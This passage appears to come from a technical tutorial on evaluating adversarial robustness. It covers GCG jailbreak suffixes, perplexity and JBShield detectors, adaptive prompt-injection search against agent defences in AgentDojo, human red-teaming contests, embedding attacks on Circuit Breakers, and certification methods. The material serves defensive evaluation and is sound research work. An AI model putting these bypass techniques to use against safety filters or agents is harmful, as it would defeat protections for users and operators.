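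Suppose one of 512 sampled swaps lowers the average loss by 0.5 and the other 511 have no effect. Without noise, GCG always picks the useful swap. If random steps add an error with a standard deviation of 1 to each measurement, the best-scoring useless swap will typically appear to lower the loss by about 3, and GCG will pick the useful swap less than 1% of the time. Averaging 100 measurements of each swap would raise this to about 97%, but would take 100 times as much computation.

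In this example, the random steps have made the failing text harder to find with a given budget, but it still exists. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that image defences of this kind often owe most of their apparent robustness to masked gradients. They also caution that the usual list of warning signs misses some cases of masking.

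Randomly changing a prompt can give some protection if small changes stop an attack from working. But testing this defence on suffixes found against the undefended model measures only whether those suffixes still work after the changes. A search that includes the random changes might find suffixes that withstand them better.

### Detecting a by-product

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter that rejects improbable text can block many of them without making the model any more robust. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on Llama-3-8B against GCG and five other kinds of attack, including handwritten prompts and harmful requests spread over a conversation. The filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts and all the prompts from the other five.

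The filter barely changed the number of harmful answers. GCG's success rate fell from 13% to 10%, and the other attacks' rates stayed the same. An evaluator who tested only GCG and reported the share of prompts blocked would have credited the filter with stopping 38% of attacks.

How well the perplexity filter stops GCG also depends on whether the search is designed to pass it. Boreiko and colleagues found that GCG loses little of its success on average when the search stays within a perplexity limit from the start.

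JBShield detects attacks by comparing the model's internal values, rather than the prompt's text, with two patterns, one typical of harmful requests and one taken from examples of a known attack. It flags a prompt only if it finds both. Its original evaluation reported a 0% success rate for versions of GCG adapted to the defence.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed a different adaptive version of GCG and tested it on Llama-3-8B. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was unsafe and JBShield did not flag the prompt. Across five settings, the average success rate was 46.2% and the maximum was 53.4%. Against the version of JBShield that also alters the model's internal values, the maximum was 30.7%.

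These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate suffix. In the strongest setting, it produced one for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of those attacks succeeded. The success rate over all requests was therefore 47%, still far above 0%.

An adaptive attack can still be weak. One early version of Derya and Sunar's attack succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. If they had stopped there, their paper would have supported the original claim about JBShield.

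### Training on the attack used in the test

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced both the set of harmful requests of that name and R2D2, a chat model trained to refuse GCG prompts. A full GCG search for each training example would have taken too long, so the training used a pool of 180 GCG prompts and kept optimising them as the model changed. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it started from the same base model and had similar training without the GCG prompts. The table gives success rates over all the text requests, including those for copyrighted text.

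| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreak prompts | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Like PAIR, TAP rewrites the request, but it explores several lines of rewriting at once. R2D2 is about six times as robust as Llama 2 when tested with GCG, but more than six times as vulnerable when tested with TAP. On the 200 standard requests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded on 76.5%.

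The training made R2D2 more robust than Zephyr against every attack in the comparison. The success rate of handwritten prompts fell from 66.0% to 13.6%, even though GCG generated none of them. But the improvement was much smaller against the attacks least like the one used in training.

R2D2's training objective may cause tests with GCG to overstate the model's robustness. The objective lowers the probability of the target phrase, which GCG is designed to raise. The model may have learned partly to avoid opening its response with that phrase, and could still comply in other words.

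A GCG test can also make a defence look worse than other tests do. Safety training made Qwen3 4B more vulnerable to GCG but less vulnerable to rewriting attacks, as described earlier.

Training a model on an adaptive attack can leave it vulnerable to other attacks if the adaptive attack keeps finding similar prompts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained Qwen3-4B on the output of an automated attacker that had settled on two main templates. The average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of these attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The training helped overall, but testing with the same attacker could not have revealed the remaining weaknesses.

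### Redesigning the attack for each defence

The results from 2018 persuaded many researchers to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no papers on defences did this in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of strategies.

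All thirteen defences were much weaker than their designers had reported. Most were no more accurate under attack than an undefended model, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive tests. The designers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One defence masked its gradients on purpose.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the defences, but no single attack would have worked against all of them. They concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. They also concluded that the original tests had not shown any benefit from the defences, but not that the ideas behind them were worthless.

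Researchers working on image defences have not found a general solution since then. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and does not protect against kinds of attack that were not used in training.

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language model defences repeated many of the earlier mistakes. Researchers often used a fixed list of old attack prompts, or ran GCG without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences with stronger, adaptive attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. Under the new attacks, the rates for most were above 90%.

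Eight of the defences were tested against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In the adaptive search, a language model proposed and revised the hidden text, with up to 800 tries. The table shows the results for seven of the defences, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

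| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change how the prompt presents untrusted text. MELON compares two runs of the agent, and the other four defences, including PIGuard, use a separate model to detect attacks. The fixed attack never succeeded against MELON or PIGuard, so they looked equally strong, but their results differed by 18 points under adaptive search. PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it, so some of its apparent protection may come from blocking useful material.

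With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack's success rate was 0% even without a defence, while adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. If a defence were added to that model, the fixed attack's success rate would still be 0%, even if the defence did nothing.

We can learn little about token-replacement attacks from these results. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods for text unreliable, because the search space is large and small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects. They used GCG against only one of the twelve defences, RPO, which adds an optimised prompt to discourage harmful answers. GCG succeeded on 96% of the requests, and an attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 98%. The experiment doesn't show how well GCG would have done against the other eleven defences.

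The results for the twelve defences also don't apply to every design. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not succeed against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can handle only some kinds of task.

A 2026 comparison of prompt injection defences by He and colleagues found a smaller gap. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that had low rates under fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MELON. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 11.5 percentage points.

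Some of the gap between the two figures may come from easier cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 chosen as vulnerable. The adaptive figure is also imprecise, since a measured rate of 50% on 40 cases has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%.

Both 2026 papers propose a replacement defence. Derya and Sunar report that their best adaptive attack on their own defence succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. He and colleagues report success rates below 10% for all six attacks on theirs. These are better tests than a single unmodified GCG run. But the designers tested their own defences, as did the designers of the thirteen defences from 2020, and a stronger attack from someone else could still raise the rates.

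### Human testers

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote hidden instructions by hand and could watch how the agent responded. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the automated search had also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search had a single run with no restarts. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The competition is therefore stronger evidence that successful attacks existed than that a typical person outperforms the search.

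The share of human attempts that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter probably didn't make the agent that much easier to attack. Different people may have worked on the two versions, or participants may have reused what they had learned. Skilled and unskilled participants also made very different numbers of attempts.

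The human results show that automated search missed attacks on nearly a third of the scenarios. A defence that passes a GCG test may therefore fail against someone without access to gradients.

### When the test is too strong

An attack can also be too strong for the claim it is meant to test. For example, Huang and colleagues trained their verifiable classifier to resist only keyboard typos. An attack that replaces whole words would surely make it fail more often, but those failures would not refute a claim about typos.

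A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under the threat model its designers had chosen, because it is often easy to find failures outside it. Tramèr and colleagues did the same, so neither group's attacks can be dismissed for breaking the designers' rules.

The dispute is harder to settle for Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers. The original paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), tested it against an attack that chooses input embeddings without requiring them to match real tokens, and reported success rates of 15.7% on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama 3 model. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, modified this attack and raised both rates to 100%.

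The new test judged 20 responses for each request, which gives the attack more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler therefore checked 20 responses from each model by hand. They found one false success, but other responses to the same request were harmful. Three of 20 responses that the judge had marked as failures were successes, so the judge does not seem to have inflated the result.

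The same attack also had a 100% success rate against ordinary versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. The attack showed that the original figures were far too low, but it can't show whether Circuit Breakers make a model any safer than no defence, since every model in the test failed completely. A defence might stop most attacks that people can type and still get the worst possible score on this test.

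The embedding attack is realistic against open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can choose its embeddings directly. Users of a private model can usually send only text, and Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong in that setting. White-box attacks such as GCG are also realistic mainly against open-weight models, although an attacker can sometimes find a suffix on one model and use it on another.

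Those who favour very strong tests also argue that an attack with no limit on its edits should always succeed, so a low success rate is a sign that the attack isn't working properly. Schwinn and Geisler recommend using the embedding attack to check an evaluation in this way. The warning proved justified in this case, as Nasr and colleagues later achieved a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench with an attack that produced real text. However, their attack used the model's output probabilities, which a public service may not provide.

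Defenders can reply that few attackers have the knowledge, access and computing power that these tests assume. A filter that stops people from reusing old attack prompts may be worth having even if an expert can get past it. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they describe as useful but limited parts of a larger defence. But they object to calling a defence robust because it stops less capable attackers, and their tests assume that the attacker knows the defence's design.

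In a test of MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, an attack without knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95%. Keeping the design secret would have prevented about a fifth of the successes in this test.

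## Checks that make a robustness result interpretable

When an attack succeeds on few inputs, evaluators can test whether the attack is too weak. Most of the checks in the table come from a list that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, mainly for image classifiers. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item.

| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
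|---|---|---|
| Random replacements at the same positions | Damage that any replacement would do | Failures that the attack missed |
| Inputs with a known solution | An attack too weak or faulty to find a failure that exists | Faults that affect the attack only on the real model |
| Exhaustive search at one replacement | Every failure one replacement away | Failures that need two or more |
| More compute until the curve flattens | A search that stopped too early | A search that is stuck |
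| Restarts | Results that depend on chance or the starting text | Failures that no starting text leads to |
| A gradient-free attack | Missing or misleading gradients | Failures that both kinds of search miss |
| Attacks transferred from an undefended model | Failures that remain but are hard to find by attacking the defence directly | Failures specific to the defended model |
| An adaptive attack | Weaknesses in the defence's own mechanism | Weaknesses that the evaluator didn't think of |

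### Planting a failure

The known-solution test on GPT-2 described earlier needed brute force to find its solutions. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* avoids this by building a failure into the classifier under test:

1. The evaluator makes random altered copies of a test image, some well inside the permitted distance and at least one exactly at the limit.
2. The evaluator keeps the whole classifier except its last layer, and trains a new last layer to separate the copies at the limit from the others.
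3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, each copy at the limit is a known failure. The evaluator then runs the original attack to see whether it finds one.

For text, the copies at the limit could be texts with exactly $r$ replacements, and the others texts with fewer.

"Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations" tests whether an attack is strong enough by modifying the defended model so that every input has an adversarial example for the attack to find. The paper applied this test to 13 published defences of image classifiers and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of the images. The original attacks on 11 of the defences fell short. One succeeded on only 4%, because part of the model kept changing during the attack when it should have stayed fixed. Correcting this and using more steps raised the attack's success rate to 100%. The same changes cut the unmodified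 defence's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to at most 1%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this flaw because its modified classifiers make no mistakes on the original images. In the other, the planted failures were so easy to find that random search found more than 75% of them. An evaluator should therefore report random search's score alongside the attack's. Planted failures can also be harder to find than real ones, so a good attack may fail the test.

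### Trying every single replacement

Exhaustive search over single replacements gives the exact robust accuracy for $r = 1$. Comparing its results with the attack's on the same model and inputs shows how many failures the attack missed. The search takes about 14,000 model runs for a 200-character story with an alphabet of 70, but about five million for a 100-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, which may be practical for only a few inputs.

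If the full search takes too much compute, random sampling is a weaker substitute. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred inputs. If these include a failure that the attack missed, the attack needs improvement. This check differs from Chan and colleagues' random control, which measures how much of the damage comes from choosing the tokens well.

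### More steps and more starts

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a modified version of GCG against Llama-3-8B with a perplexity filter. On 50 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with 100 steps and 99.3% with up to 500, so stopping at 100 would have made the filter look slightly useful.

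A flat loss curve can also mean the search is stuck. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss in the standard attack on image classifiers often levels off after a few steps. Their version, which adjusts its step size as it goes, reached a higher loss with the same number of steps.

Restarts matter especially when results vary between runs. One version of the attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of the requests in three runs that differed only in the random seed, so a single run could have made the attack look either weak or strong. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten starting points.

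### Attacks of different kinds

Croce and Hein combined four attacks, one of them gradient-free, into a standard test called AutoAttack. It counts a model as failing on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds. They ran it on 49 image classifiers without random steps. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

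One of these classifiers had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%. One gradient attack never succeeded against it, another cut its accuracy to 32.3%, and the gradient-free attack cut it to 20.4%. Accuracy fell to 18.5% when an image counted as broken if any of the four attacks succeeded on it, so the other attacks broke some images that the gradient-free attack missed. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, to which evaluators should add attacks designed for the particular defence.

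When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack on images, Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of gradient masking. It is weaker evidence for text, where gradients are often poor guides even without a defence. Chen and colleagues' attack against the perplexity filter succeeded 42.7% of the time on average when it used the gradient to choose candidates, compared with 88.0% when it did not. The gradient-prediction experiments described earlier lacked a comparison like this. The filter may have contributed to the lower success rate with the gradient, so the result might not hold for an undefended model.

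Chen and colleagues also tested defended versions of Llama-3-8B with suffixes found on the undefended model, where they always worked. They then repeated the search against each complete defended system. The table shows how often the model refused, judged by a list of refusal phrases.

| Defence | Transferred suffixes | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
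| Safety reminder in the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Trained defensive prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking | 100% | 80% |

Testing with transferred suffixes alone would have made all six defences look nearly perfect. Transferred attacks are informative mainly when they succeed on inputs where the direct attack fails.

The last two defences alter the input at random. Chen and colleagues doubt that these defences are as robust as the figures suggest, because 20 free tokens should be enough to change the apparent meaning of a request. For such defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random choices and running the attack again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness to see when the success rate drops.

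### An unlimited budget

If an attack can put any token at every position, it can turn the input into any other text of the same length. Unless the classifier gives every text of that length the same label, at least one of these texts will get a different label from the input. Every input then has a successful replacement, so a perfect attack would succeed on 100% of inputs.

If success levels off at 70%, the attack has missed a solution on 30% of the inputs. The cause may be a programming error, masked gradients or too few steps. The budget may also be more restrictive than it seems. With short synonym lists, for example, an attack may be unable to change the model's prediction even if it can replace every word.

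Running an attack with no limit on how many tokens it can replace tests only the attack. An unlimited attack may turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, in which case the new label is right. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how large a change the unlimited attack needed instead of its success rate. The expectation that an unlimited attack will succeed also doesn't apply to attacks that only add a suffix, since the original request stays in the prompt and there may be no suffix that works.

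### Errors in the software

GCG can find token sequences that no user could enter, partly because a service may tokenize the text differently where the suffix meets the rest of the prompt. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), an attack and evaluation toolkit, checks the whole conversation for this problem instead of the suffix alone. In 3,000 GCG runs, this broader check rejected an additional 2% of the 750,000 candidates and affected 94% of the runs. An evaluation that counts such candidates overstates what an attacker could do through the service.

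An error in the attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. When Chen and colleagues stopped ensuring that the tokens used in the search matched those the model received, their attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3%.

The toolkit also records model queries, time and FLOPs, with separate figures for the search and for sampling responses, and tests the prompt after every step. It assumes that the defence is part of the model, so evaluators themselves have to add defences that alter or filter the input.

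### Certified lower bounds

All the checks so far can lower an estimate of robust accuracy, but of them only exhaustive search also shows that the estimate can't fall further. A certificate shows this too, by proving that no permitted text makes the model fail on a given input.

Jia and colleagues used the original text to set a fixed list of acceptable words for each position. An earlier attack recomputed its lists after every change, so it could replace the same word repeatedly and drift away from the original meaning. With fixed lists, the choice at one position doesn't affect what is allowed at another, and the set of permitted texts is known before the attack starts.

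Giving all words with similar meanings the same embedding would ensure that replacing one with another changes nothing, but it can also give words with opposite meanings the same embedding. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, the neighbours to theirs, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group, which included both "excellent" and "terrible".

Interval bounds can certify that no combination of permitted word substitutions will make a model misclassify an input. For each position, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each embedding entry among the permitted words. It then computes bounds on the outputs of each later layer, up to the final scores. The input is certified if the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case these bounds allow.

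Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because interval bounds can fail to certify a prediction that no allowed substitution changes. Suppose a position allows two words, with embeddings $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, so each entry lies between 1 and 2. If the next layer adds the entries, both words give 3, but the intervals allow any sum from 2 to 4. If the right label requires a sum of at least 2.5, the model labels both words correctly, but the intervals can't certify this. Jia and colleagues trained models to keep these intervals narrow.

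The next table gives their results for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attack was a genetic search that did not use gradients.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| With random permitted substitutions | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| To narrow the intervals | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The second and last models differ by only three points in accuracy under attack. But the last model's robust accuracy is at least 72.4% and the second model's is at most 70.8%, so the last is certainly more robust on these test sentences, which the attack results alone couldn't have shown.

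The certificates were also quick to compute. For one film-review classifier, 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. The drawback was lower accuracy on unaltered reviews, 81% compared with 89% after ordinary training.

### How far certification has come

Interval bounds fail if an attack can put any token at any position. The intervals then have to cover the whole vocabulary at every position, so they are the same for every text of a given length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead bounds how much one character edit can change a classifier's scores. If the right label leads by 5 points and one edit can reduce the lead by at most 2, no two edits can change the answer. The method certified 38.80% of news stories against one edit and 13.93% against two, but only for small convolutional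 networks.

For larger models, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and averages the results. Suppose the defence masks each token with probability $\beta$, and an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks cover all the replaced tokens, and the model receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. If the average score was $p$ before the attack, then afterwards it is at least

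$$p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

If the score is 0.99 with 90% of the tokens masked, it is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.52 after six replacements and 0.47 after seven, so with a threshold of 0.5 the certificate covers six. But a model that receives only a tenth of the text will rarely score that high. With 10% masked and the same starting score, a single replacement lowers the guaranteed score to 0.09.

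*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proves that a similar certificate disappears as the model receives more of the text. This is a limit of the method and doesn't show that a model reading the full text fails on slightly altered inputs.

Chen and colleagues certified GPT-4o as a detector of harmful requests, using random replacement of 10% of the tokens. On average, its verdict was safe from about two token replacements, which is close to their estimate of how many a request can take before it stops being harmful. But they used a million random copies per request and a detection threshold of 0.0046%. In further tests, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average number of certified replacements to zero. The certificate covers only the detector's verdict, not a chat model's answer.

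Some robustness guarantees depend on an assumption about the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives one for SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt. The guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed, so it doesn't cover a suffix that still works after that many changes. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models only against synonym replacements, and uses ready-made synonym lists to reduce computation.

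### Sampling error

If an attack fails on all 200 test inputs, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 1.5%. This is the success rate $p$ at which the chance of 200 failures, $(1-p)^{200}$, equals 5%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs, so an upper limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 inputs without a success.

This limit applies only to the attack the evaluator ran, with the same settings. A stronger attack might succeed on all 200 inputs. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about. Ten runs on each of 20 inputs don't count as 200 inputs, because an attack that fails on an input once is likely to fail on it again. Similarly, a certificate covers only the input it was computed for.

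### A worked report

The following report is for an invented spam filter that replaces rare words with common ones before classifying an email.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | 100 million parameters |
| Inputs | 200 spam emails of about 100 tokens, drawn at random from those caught both with and without the defence |
| Effect on ordinary mail | Correctly delivered: 99.0% without the defence, 98.2% with it |
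| Success | The filter classifies the altered spam as ordinary mail |
| Position budget | 1, 2, 4 or 8 replacements |
| Permitted tokens | Up to 20 synonyms per position, fixed from the original email |
| Compute | Up to 40,000 loss measurements per attack, email and budget, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs |
| Attacks | Adaptive gradient attack with ten restarts, gradient-free search, and attacks transferred from the undefended filter |

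An email counts as broken if any attack succeeds within the budget, so a success at a smaller budget also counts at larger ones. The random control puts random permitted tokens at the positions the attack changed.

| Replacements | No defence | With defence (95% interval) | Random control, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 3.0% (1.4–6.4%) | 0.5% |
| 2 | 41.0% | 5.5% (3.1–9.6%) | 1.0% |
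| 4 | 66.0% | 9.5% (6.2–14.4%) | 1.5% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 15.5% (11.1–21.2%) | 2.5% |

With eight replacements, the gradient attack broke 28 emails. The gradient-free search broke 22, including three that the gradient attack had missed, and the transferred attacks added none, for a total of 31. Doubling the compute from 20,000 to 40,000 measurements raised the total only from 30 to 31. A gradient attack that did not account for the word-replacement step broke seven.

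The gradient attack found 48 of 50 planted failures, while random search found six. The gradient attack succeeded on all 200 emails when it could put any token at any position. An exhaustive search of single-token replacements found six failures, including one that the gradient attack had missed.

The attacks therefore seem to work properly, but the true failure rate at eight replacements is probably somewhat higher than 15.5%. For one replacement, the exhaustive search supports an exact statement: 97.0% of these emails have no failing version. For eight, with no certificate, the evidence supports only this:

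> Three attacks got 15.5% of 200 randomly drawn spam emails past the defended filter (95% interval 11.1% to 21.2%), compared with 88.0% without the defence. The attacks could make up to eight replacements from fixed synonym lists, and each could use up to 40,000 loss measurements. A stronger attack might succeed more often.
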